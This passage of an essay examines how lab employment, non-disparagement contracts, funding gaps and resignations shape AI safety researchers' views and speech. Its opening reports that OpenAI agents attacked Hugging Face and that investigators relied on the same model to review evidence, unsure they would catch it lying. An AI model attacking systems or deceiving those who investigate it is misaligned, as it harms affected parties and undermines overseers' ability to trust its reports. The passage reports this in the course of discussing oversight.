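- There was too much to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have.

METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, more than a third of what CHAI's founding grant provided in a year. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that METR needs good relations with labs, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They wrote that this concern had affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

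They called the investigation an excellent precedent. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* was less impressed, and criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies wouldn't agree. METR also thought a full investigation needed more than six days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal to trace bad behaviour back to particular training runs, work that METR thought could take weeks or months.

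The investigation was still worth having. The investigators published detailed findings about a serious failure at a lab, which ARC Evals had no right to do in 2023, and they got better evidence by complaining about the evidence they had. An employee might have seen more but would have had less freedom to publish it. The weakness is that OpenAI could have refused to let the investigators in.

### LawZero and the gap in resources

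In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and longtime University of Montreal researcher, launched LawZero, a nonprofit meant to build safer AI away from commercial pressure. It had raised $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and, again, Open Philanthropy (Nolan, 2025, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*). Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate the probability that an answer is correct and act as a guardrail for more powerful agents. Unlike METR, LawZero aims to build its own AI, so a shortage of computing power hinders it much more directly.

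By the standards of 2016, $30 million is a lot of money for an independent safety group. CHAI's two five-year grants together came to $17.5 million. Donors have generally become more generous since then. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a single grant of $22.7 million to the nonprofit, which studies trends in AI, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026.

The labs have grown much faster than the safety organisations outside them. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about seven times CHAI's average annual grant. In 2026 Anthropic had a reported $70 billion in annualised revenue. Revenue is not the same as research spending, but if Anthropic spent only 1% of that revenue on research, it would be spending $700 million a year, about 23 times the $30 million LawZero had raised at its launch.

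The gap affects hiring as well as computing. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limited METR's recruitment, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". METR was once willing to take donations from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as those donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company, which makes it more independent but rules out some of the richest people who care about its work.

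## How lab employment affects what researchers believe and say

Lab employees have much stronger ties to their company than an outside group like METR does. They draw a salary, usually own shares, and spend most of the week with colleagues who think the company's work is worth doing. Critics of lab jobs feared that even careful people would come to think and talk like their employers.

### Four explanations for optimistic staff

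Suppose researchers at labs are more optimistic about AI than researchers elsewhere, or at least sound more optimistic. At least four things could explain this, and each would leave different evidence:

- Selection: optimists are more likely to join a lab and to stay. Their views would already differ from other people's before their first day, and would change little afterwards.
- Social conformity: people pick up the views of those around them. Their opinions would move towards their own team's after they joined, and they would struggle to name the argument that persuaded them.
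- Financial stakes: shareholders have a reason to believe that the company's success is good for the world. People with more equity would be more optimistic than colleagues in similar jobs, and some would change their minds after selling.
- Limits on speech: contracts, loyalty or worry about their careers stop people from saying what they think. Their anonymous answers would be gloomier than their public ones, and they would speak differently once a restriction ended.

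Selection can produce a large difference in opinion without changing anyone's mind. In an invented example, a lab makes offers to 50 optimists and 50 pessimists. If 60% of the optimists and 20% of the pessimists accept, the lab gets 30 optimists and 10 pessimists. If 10% of the optimists and 30% of the pessimists then quit each year, about 22 optimists and 3 pessimists remain after three years. Optimists now make up about 86% of the group, and a visitor could easily conclude that the lab had persuaded them.

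Conformity and money are greater risks for someone deciding whether to join. Many people planned to learn at a lab and leave if it became reckless, but that plan works only if they can still recognise recklessness.

### Testimony from 2021 and 2022

In October 2021, Geoffrey Irving attributed the silence of former OpenAI staff to their feeling "both constrained and conflicted" (*All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*). He included himself, because he had left for DeepMind in 2019 and so had a conflict of interest whenever he talked about OpenAI.

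Irving didn't explain what constrained him, but it probably wasn't a contract with OpenAI. He later said that he had never been under a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise a company, and he had left OpenAI too early to own any of its shares. Confidentiality, his new job and ordinary professional caution are likelier explanations. He has since left the labs and become blunter. He told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could probably slow AI down by agreeing to do so, but that no lab's chief executive wanted to hear the argument.

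Two of the experts who answered 80,000 Hours anonymously were more worried about what lab staff believed. One told readers to assume that their workplace affects them psychologically. In this expert's experience, people at capabilities labs tended to have or develop the view that alignment would be fairly easy, which the expert guessed was largely due to motivated reasoning and conformity. They were most excited by researchers who spent part of their careers inside labs and part outside, and they warned that people could get comfortable being promoted repeatedly and never get round to the most important safety work.

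The other expert described someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends there and comes to appreciate the systems. Eventually this person agrees that the risk is overblown, without having heard any argument that would have convinced them at the start. The expert supported taking a capabilities job to build skills, but only for people who kept friends who worried about AI and continued reading about the risks.

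These warnings are sensible, but they don't establish how often working at a lab changes researchers' views. "Have or develop" includes people who already held such views when they joined, as well as those who conformed later, and the second expert said only that such a story would not be surprising. People can also change their minds for good reasons that they can't put into words. For example, a researcher who works with language models every day may learn something true about how easy they are to correct. But Christiano, who had seen OpenAI from inside, also suspected that wishful thinking affected what people there believed about acceleration.

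### Hilton's defence of OpenAI

Jacob Hilton still worked at OpenAI when he wrote *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. Sam Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, reviewed a draft, and nine other people gave feedback. Hilton wrote that publishing it was his choice and that the views were his own.

He confirmed some of what critics believed. He counted 100 researchers in capabilities, 30 in alignment and 15 in policy, together around half of the organisation, and said most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk. He rejected several other beliefs, including that OpenAI's leaders dismissed existential risk and that they were unaware of race dynamics. As evidence, he pointed to the Charter, to a team that advised the leaders on avoiding existential risk, and to Ilya Sutskever's recent decision to spend half his time on safety.

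Hilton's opinions of OpenAI were mostly favourable. He thought its leaders cared about existential risk and disagreed with their critics largely about facts, such as how fast AI would improve. He called OpenAI a great place to work for someone who wanted to reduce the danger. But he thought it should put more effort into alignment and that GPT-3 had encouraged competition. If he had to choose between speeding up and slowing down OpenAI's capabilities work, he guessed he would slow it down. Altman and Murati's review evidently didn't remove all criticism, though outsiders can't tell what Hilton would have written without it.

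One reader answered with a parody in which an employee of the tobacco company Philip Morris International clears up misconceptions about it. The employee admits that most of its staff make or market cigarettes and that most did not join to reduce the harm from smoking, but says the company is also working on alternatives. Another reader, Adam Scholl, thought the comparison was overstated because he expected Philip Morris to be more deliberately deceptive than Hilton, but he still found it useful. A list of true statements can reassure people unduly if it answers claims that critics never made. Critics said that OpenAI was making the race worse, but few had claimed that it didn't know about race dynamics.

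Hilton replied that rhetoric like this would discourage OpenAI's employees from talking to the alignment community. When someone told him that an OpenAI employee shouldn't say such a thing, he apologised in case it had sounded like a threat. Scholl thought the same worry had kept outsiders quiet for years. He had heard much harsher criticism of OpenAI in private than in public, and suspected that people were being polite so that the company would listen to them later.

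### What Hilton's change of mind proves

Hilton left OpenAI within a year of publishing the post, and he has reviewed it three times since:

| Date | His position | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Employee | The leaders care about existential risk |
| December 2023 | Former employee under a non-disparagement agreement | The post was useful, but people found it more defensive than he intended; he regretted bringing up the departures to Anthropic |
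| May 2024 | Former employee with a financial interest, released from the agreement around this time | Nearly all the individual points hold up, but he is less sure what the leaders believed or cared about |
| March 2026 | Former employee | Many of the claims are out of date, and the leaders have a strong tendency to mislead |

The timing fits the idea that a contract had held Hilton back. His review was mild while the agreement was in force, even though OpenAI's board had removed Altman only weeks before, and Hilton became more critical around the time he was released from it. But that was also when the public learned about the agreements. Hilton got new evidence about the leaders' honesty at about the same time as he became free to discuss it, so the timing doesn't show whether he had been holding back or had changed his mind.

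In 2024 he stood by the staff numbers and almost everything else that an outsider could in principle check. But he was no longer confident about what OpenAI's leaders had believed, and he thought he might have overstated how good a place the company was to work. He had learned less about the leaders from his access to them than he had thought, although such access is supposed to be one of the advantages of working at a lab.

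A change of mind after leaving doesn't prove that the job caused the earlier opinion. People who leave also get new colleagues, who may influence their views, and some leave with a grievance. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common pattern at technology companies, in which executives lose interest in a team of idealists and cut its funding, and some of the team then speak out. These people have learned something about the company but are also angry with it.

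Two people from the same team at a lab can also reach opposite conclusions about its leaders. Irving hired the engineer Chelsea Voss to work on alignment at OpenAI in 2019, the year he left. In November 2023, while Irving was publicly criticising OpenAI's leaders, Voss (2023) wrote that Altman and Greg Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again". Selection, conformity and financial stakes could each explain why Voss, who stayed, has the higher opinion of them, but she and Irving may also have had different experiences.

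The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is a useful comparison because he had less to lose. He spent about two years on leave at OpenAI as a contractor, without equity and, as far as he knew, without a non-disparagement agreement. *Openness on OpenAI*, his May 2024 post, describes the people he met there as "dead serious" about making AI go well, though he had dealt mostly with people interested in safety. The two people who recruited him had just resigned, so he could easily have been more critical. His favourable view shows that people can think well of a lab without holding equity or being bound by a non-disparagement agreement. One reader objected that a cynical inner circle would hardly have spoken candidly to him. Aaronson replied that sincerity was by far the simplest explanation, and that most of those who had left seemed to see the leaders' motives much as he did.

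### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. She wrote, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

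*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) compiled what was known about who had signed non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI had used them since at least 2017, though the threat to equity applied only to people who left in 2019 or later, because OpenAI had no shares before then. More than 500 former employees may have signed, possibly including Paul Christiano, by then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. OpenAI did not treat everyone alike. Holden Karnofsky and Irving said they had not signed, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given Hilton feedback on his post, refused to.

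The ban on disclosure made it harder to interpret anyone's silence. Let *p* be the share of former staff who have serious criticisms, and *s* the chance that a critic speaks publicly. Among those who stay silent, the share of critics is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

Suppose 40% of the people who could speak about a lab are critical of it. If half of the critics speak when they are free to, only 25% of the silent people are critics, so silence is mildly reassuring. If a contract reduces the share of critics who speak to 5%, then 39% of the silent people are critics, and silence is almost no evidence of what people think. Outsiders who didn't know about the contract would be reassured for no good reason. For this reason, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* asked everyone who was free of the company's non-disparagement agreement to say so, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable.

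OpenAI backed down within a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports on a message telling former employees that the company had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its exit documents, and it released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to cancel equity, but according to Gizmodo, leaked documents showed that he and other executives had signed papers that contained it.

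The release was incomplete. One person who worked at OpenAI in 2017 got an email that ended the ban on criticism but didn't mention the ban on disclosure, and had to ask for permission to say so. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone, either by email or on request, except those with mutual agreements. She named Sutskever as one of these and thought Anthropic's leaders probably were too. Amodei has openly criticised OpenAI's leaders since then, so any agreement he had must have ended or allowed him to say a good deal.

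### How much did the contracts matter?

Beth Barnes of METR signed an agreement when she left OpenAI. She had assumed that it couldn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She agreed that many researchers felt unable to criticise labs honestly outside a small circle, but she thought other things mattered more:

- Confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person saw inside the lab, whether or not it is flattering.
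- The labs' informal power. They can become less keen to collaborate, or make life harder for a critic's friends who still work there.
- Researchers' wish to be neutral experts and not campaigners.

Events after the release support her. Hundreds of people became free to speak at about the same time, but according to Piper, the overwhelming majority made no immediate public comment. If the contracts had been the main thing keeping them quiet, a burst of criticism should have followed. Hilton suggested that some still feared retaliation, others were taking their time, and most didn't want to attack a former employer. A count of what these people said before and after the release would be a better test, but nobody seems to have made one.

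Hilton and others also disagreed about former staff who now evaluated AI for governments or nonprofits. Hilton called the agreements highly inappropriate but doubted they had affected much official work, because evaluators rarely need to disparage a company. Another reader replied that even if someone truthfully swore the agreement had never influenced them, outsiders would be unwise to believe it. This is a good reason to require disclosure even if Hilton was right about the work.

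Financial ties were also hard to cut. Barnes wanted to give up her OpenAI shares because of her work at METR, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and didn't let her donate the shares or give them to a colleague. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, and she sold all of it in 2023.

The law has changed a little since then. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids the developers of the largest models from silencing or punishing employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't give anyone a right to tell the public, so most of the pressures Barnes listed remain.

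### Speaking out on the payroll

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed without resigning. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

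Hubinger is at least as worried about AI as researchers elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, or 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of AI. Money didn't stop Hubinger from speaking out either, although Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, at which even a 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million.

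But a lab can tolerate some kinds of candour more easily than others. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were still racing because they believed no competitor would be as responsible. Someone who believes that can say that AI may kill everyone and still keep building it. Hubinger said in the same post that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Some critics suspect that the companies use frightening statements to raise their valuations, although admitting that there is no plan would be an odd way to do that.

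The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" is limited as evidence in the same way. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that its signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. Senior executives signed too, so an ordinary employee risked little by signing. Better evidence would be how often employees publicly oppose a particular decision by their own lab, such as a release, and what happens to them afterwards.

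Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and expressed more fear in private. Outsiders who take lab staff's calm public statements as a sign of conformity may therefore underestimate how worried they are.

### Conformity outside the labs

Independent researchers also have friends, employers and reputations that can influence what they believe and say. In the comments on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth accused OpenAI's staff of paying lip service to safety. He doubted that they had seriously considered whether their projects would make extinction more likely, or that they would have dropped a project if they had concluded it would. Christiano replied that he had discussed this question with the team behind WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, and believed the project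 probably wouldn't have gone ahead if the case against it had been stronger. Wentworth accepted that this falsified his claim and corrected his comment. Oliver Habryka, who considered WebGPT one of OpenAI's most harmful projects, was surprised to learn how many of the people behind it seemed to care mainly about safety.

These outsiders had been wrong about people some of them knew reasonably well, and they changed their minds when an insider gave them evidence. Voss recalled a smaller example from her first job, when she was a young member of the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong. A colleague in effective altruism noticed she was being cliquish and gently reminded her to listen to everyone else too.

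A small survey from 2021 gives some idea of how views differed between organisations. It asked people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people answered, and some gave their affiliation:

| Affiliation | People | Lowest and highest answer | Median |
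|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 10% to 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2% to 30% | 26% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 6% to 50% | 42.5% |
| MIRI | 5 | 66% to 98% | 70% |

The median risk estimate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had no products to sell, was lower than OpenAI's, so the gap between OpenAI and MIRI does not by itself show that working at a lab makes people complacent. MIRI is the outlier, and its most optimistic respondent was gloomier than anyone at the other three organisations. The samples are tiny, and respondents chose whether to answer and whether to name their employer. The survey also can't separate selection from conformity, at MIRI or anywhere else.

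No published study seems to have followed the same researchers into and out of the labs. A good one would question people confidentially when they received an offer and every year afterwards, including those who turned it down. 80,000 Hours would be well placed to start one because it advises many people at about that point. In the meantime, researchers can write down, before their first day at a lab, how dangerous they think AI is and what the lab would have to do to make them quit.

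## Legitimation and whether to discourage lab jobs, from 2022

Even a researcher who keeps a clear head at a lab can affect what other people think of it. When Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, he worried that people would take his decision as a stronger endorsement than it was and trust the company too much. He tried to prevent this by publishing his disagreements in an essay. He put the chance that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic itself would play an important role in that. But a job applicant or a senator who hears only that a well-known writer on AI risk works at Anthropic won't know about these views.

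### How a safety team could help a lab race

The legitimation argument extends Carlsmith's worry to whole teams. A respected safety team helps a lab hire people who would otherwise refuse to work there, including some who go on to build its models. It reassures regulators and the public, who then demand fewer restrictions. It also makes racing look responsible, because the lab's leaders can say that somebody will build AGI, so it should be someone careful.

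*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings about AI before they had companies, and that academics are just as worried. The warnings are probably sincere, but sincere warnings can attract recruits just as well as cynical ones.

The best evidence concerns recruitment. OpenAI's founders had favoured openness partly because it helped them to hire. Samin argues in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that OpenAI's nonprofit structure once attracted a lot of talent and that Anthropic's public talk about safety now does the same. Jacob Coxon, for example, joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety, according to Antonin's *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026), and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Nobody knows how typical he was. It would help to know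 whether more people turned down OpenAI's capabilities jobs after Dario Amodei's group left, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such figures.

The evidence about regulators is weaker. If a good reputation protected a lab, officials should sometimes cite its safety work as a reason to leave it alone. Anthropic warned prospective investors of nearly the reverse. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list almost every risk they can think of in these filings, so this doesn't prove much, but it suggests that a reputation for safety can also provoke opposition.

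Defenders of lab jobs reply that a lab without safety staff would race anyway, and less carefully. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued that too many people in AI don't want to slow down. He expects that Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out, partly because they could hire the people who want to work at the frontier. OpenAI's history gives him some support, since the company launched ChatGPT less than two years after Amodei and his colleagues left. But Jan Leike was building up its alignment team in the meantime, so this doesn't show how well OpenAI could have recruited without one.

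The two sides disagree about how much a lab's speed depends on its reputation. A safety researcher who lends a lab respectability does little harm if the lab could race just as fast with a bad reputation. If the lab needs a good one, safety researchers could slow it down by refusing to work there, but those already on staff would also have more bargaining power while they stayed.

### Agrippa's question

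In 2022 Agrippa, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why they kept meeting "so many damned capabilities researchers and AI salespeople" in the movement. Agrippa had thought most people in EA considered capabilities work terrible, and could think of nothing legal that was worse. But Agrippa had just asked someone who sold AI about the ethics of the job and got little more than a shrug. 80,000 Hours was still advertising ordinary jobs at OpenAI.

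Agrippa argued for ostracizing capabilities researchers. People in EA would shun a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry, and Agrippa thought capabilities work was worse. Social pressure works on people who care what a group thinks of them, and Agrippa cited their own veganism as an example. On this view, a movement that treats capabilities researchers as members in good standing endorses their work.

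Most replies defended tolerance. One commenter thought the strongest reason was that if people in EA avoided the top labs, less careful people would take the jobs. The commenter also gave some weight to coordination, since a few leading labs might agree to wait where many would race. But this is a reason to have fewer leading labs, and people worried about safety had recently added one by founding Anthropic.

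Another reply was that, for many people, capabilities work was the best preparation for safety work, and that someone who split a career equally between the two would probably do much more good than someone who never worked on AI. Agrippa asked how many people ever moved on to safety work and suspected that most didn't, but nobody in the thread had a figure.

One participant paraphrased Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, as reasoning that tolerance was worthwhile if it produced one safety researcher for every five capabilities researchers. This can be made more precise. Let *g* be the good that the safety researcher does, *h* the harm that each capabilities researcher does, and *a* the share of those five whom a lab could not have replaced. If the movement would lose all six people by being less tolerant, tolerance is better when

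*g* > 5*ah*

If *g* and *h* are equal, the defence of tolerance holds only if *a* is less than one fifth, meaning that the labs could have replaced more than four of the five anyway. The defence therefore depends heavily on replaceability, unless a safety researcher does much more good than a capabilities researcher does harm.

Others feared that ostracism would backfire. The safety community was much smaller than the field it hoped to persuade, and researchers who felt insulted might turn against alignment work. Agrippa replied that nobody in EA would give young-earth creationists more respect just because there are a lot of them, and that what mattered was status inside the movement, which members could feel losing. Someone pointed out that top machine learning researchers had their own social circles and might not care what EA thought. Shunning would achieve less with such people, but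 it would also do less damage, since those who never wanted the movement's approval have less reason to resent losing it. The risk is probably greatest with people who are curious about safety but undecided.

One commenter praised the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Agrippa agreed that having people on the inside seemed useful, but found it hard to imagine what a worried researcher could have done at the Manhattan Project to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. In June 1945, a group of project scientists in Chicago led by James Franck urged the US government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, but the government bombed two cities without a demonstration. Joseph Rotblat had left the project in 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and later shared a Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Neither the scientists who stayed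 nor Rotblat prevented an arms race. But the comparison is unfair to safety teams in one respect. The bomb did what its designers wanted, so the project had no close equivalent of alignment research, which could make the technology itself less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Agrippa also suggested a milder alternative to ostracism, in which people who took capabilities jobs for good reasons could make commitments, and others in EA could shun those who broke them. Agrippa ran a group of cryptocurrency investors whose members promised in advance to give away everything they made beyond $2 million after tax, and didn't expect anyone to believe in their altruism without such a promise. Agrippa didn't say what the lab employees should commit to. An obvious choice would be a date for moving to safety work, which would also have helped to show how many people ever made the move.

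### Where is the line?

By March 2023 some people in EA were criticising safety staff as well. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), Eevee described overhearing someone at a party tease a friend for working at a large safety organisation that also advanced capabilities. Eevee thought people could criticise organisations but should not criticise individuals' career choices unless asked, because outsiders rarely know why someone took a job.

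Few of the commenters agreed. Oliver Habryka wrote that a person's standing in EA should depend partly on their career, since most of their effect on the world comes from it. He knew of no career as harmful as cutting-edge work on AGI capabilities. He reacted differently to people in safety jobs, but warned that a company could call almost anything safety work, including work on human feedback whose main result was billions of dollars in revenue. He thought that if the label was enough to hire the most talented people in EA, the movement would probably make the world worse.

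The commenter Larks thought it was often very good for people in EA to work at these companies, because somebody had to persuade AI researchers to care about safety. But Larks also thought it absurd to wait for an invitation before criticising a harmful choice, and compared this to saying nothing to a friend who plans to drive drunk. Another commenter, levin, argued that polite criticism also tests whether people are acting in good faith, because those who are should have an answer, and their friends learn something if they don't. Søren Elverlin gave a single anecdote about the kind of person Agrippa had complained about. At a party, Elverlin had met an Anthropic developer who worked on capabilities and put the chance of doom at 50%, but didn't seem to have thought much about safety.

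These commenters mostly defended criticism, a much smaller step than ostracism. Habryka went further and didn't want capabilities researchers to benefit from the movement's trust and institutions without a very good reason.

In 2026 someone returned to the Agrippa thread and asked a commenter, apparently Ngo, for his thoughts "4 years later". In 2022 he had argued that capabilities work might be among the most harmful jobs in its direct effects but was also among the most valuable for gaining skills. He had therefore preferred charity to ostracism, at least until people could learn as much by going straight into alignment. He now conceded that Agrippa had been "significantly closer to the correct position than I was".

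But he thought they had both missed a better position, which was to question whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research. If the two were so similar, it was strange to call one extremely good and the other extremely bad. The difficulty of drawing that line makes ostracism harder to justify, because its supporters have to know whom to shun. It also weakens his own earlier defence, which assumed that people could learn from harmful work and then switch to clearly different work. The history of human feedback shows how blurred the line can be. However, many jobs, such as selling AI or training a larger model so that a company can sell it, aren't alignment research by any ordinary definition.

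### Bengio asks safety staff to leave

On 8 October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had spent years playing down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out.

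He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. The chief executives had talked about the danger for years without doing enough about it. Bengio rejected each American company's belief that it had to win because only it would use the technology morally, and the argument that the United States had to beat China. He didn't expect governments to regulate in time.

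Bengio said he wasn't judging the people who stayed, and he accepted that they had real reasons, especially their access to far more information and resources than the public has. He was also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million, nearly seven times what it raised at its launch. This gives him a stake in his own advice, but it also makes the advice more practical than it would have been in 2022, because there are now more jobs to leave for.

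Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to put too little effort into safety. He had planned to explain his reasons at some point, and Coxon prompted him to do so that week.

Coxon's resignation is the best evidence that resigning publicly can work. His post got more than 115 million views, by Antonin's account. He left before his shares vested, which made it hard to accuse him of trying to raise their value. Matthew Yglesias, a political writer who had followed AI safety for years, didn't think much of the news at first. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026), he linked the size of the story to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier. Others who resign may get much less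 attention if there has been no recent disaster or they are the tenth to do it. Coxon's warning also carried weight because he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so people who never join a lab can't copy him.

In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander argued that alignment researchers should stay at careful AI companies. SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the view that a careful company should stop even if its competitors don't, and that its worried employees should quit. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, ideally for decades. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible, to pause together just before superintelligence, and to use their whole lead to work on alignment with the help of very advanced AI. He doesn't want their alignment teams to resign because the lead would be of little use without good ones. This is close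 to what he wrote in 2015, when he hoped that the best researchers would give the careful Dr. Good a head start.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan was thoughtful in tone but the same in practice as the cruder case for beating foreign rivals, since in both, people decide that they are the good guys and speed up. Buterin wanted rules that would still make the world better if everyone followed them. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that his first choice was still a pause by everyone and his second was a pause among the most careful companies.

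Buterin's objection is strong because every lab can describe itself as the careful one. Alexander's plan differs from ordinary racing only if the leader stops at the end, when it would give up the most by stopping. Carlsmith, who had good reason to think well of his new employer, Anthropic, wrote that it might at some point have to drop out of the race alone, and that he wished he were more confident it would.

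Geoffrey Irving thought Alexander had argued against the weakest version of his opponents' view. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposed that a company stop capabilities research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody else paused. Safety researchers would keep their jobs, and the company would lose some time but not its whole position. The researchers could campaign for this plan from inside a lab, which they couldn't do if they quit or quietly carried on.

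### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The day before, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers say that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

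*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the organisers' more detailed claims. The organisers said Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to investors as a core advantage. They also said it had removed promises to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for when to slow down or add safeguards, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

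More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included Irving; Nate Soares of MIRI, which had long considered the labs harmful; Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the off-switch problem at Berkeley; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Such different people can't all have the same reason for objecting to Anthropic, and their signatures don't prove that safety branding has made the company develop AI faster. The signatures of Irving and Soares are more informative, because both have spent years on alignment and know the people involved.

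The signers singled out Anthropic because of its reputation, although they said its rivals were racing too. This applies the legitimation argument to a whole company. A company that uses claims about safety to recruit and raise money can reasonably expect closer scrutiny than companies that never made those claims, even though this can seem to punish the lab that talks most about safety.

Anthropic argues in its defence that its reputation does good. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company wanted "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful. City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* that the company had responded to Coxon in September by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Steven Adler, a former safety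 researcher at OpenAI, was not persuaded. He told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

Anthropic and its critics agree that a reputation for safety is worth money. That gives companies a reason to be safer only if customers, recruits and investors can tell real precautions from good publicity. If they can't, a company can get most of the benefit by hiring respected people and describing their work well.

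Staff can make this a little easier for outsiders. One employee, replying on LessWrong to an earlier attack on Anthropic, strongly disagreed with it and said that if they had agreed, they would have quit and spoken out years ago. They had written down lines in advance and would leave if the company crossed any of them. A reader asked what the lines were. Private lines may protect an employee's own judgment, but other people need to know the lines to work out what it means that the employee is still there.

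## Eleven experts answer, and career advice changes, 2022–2026

While forum users argued about shunning capabilities researchers, 80,000 Hours asked people it considered better informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. It approached 22 people it knew to have a range of views, and eleven answered. It published their answers in full, anonymously and almost unedited. The survey probably dates from 2022, because one expert cites attendance at a conference in December 2021 and another refers to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as a future model.

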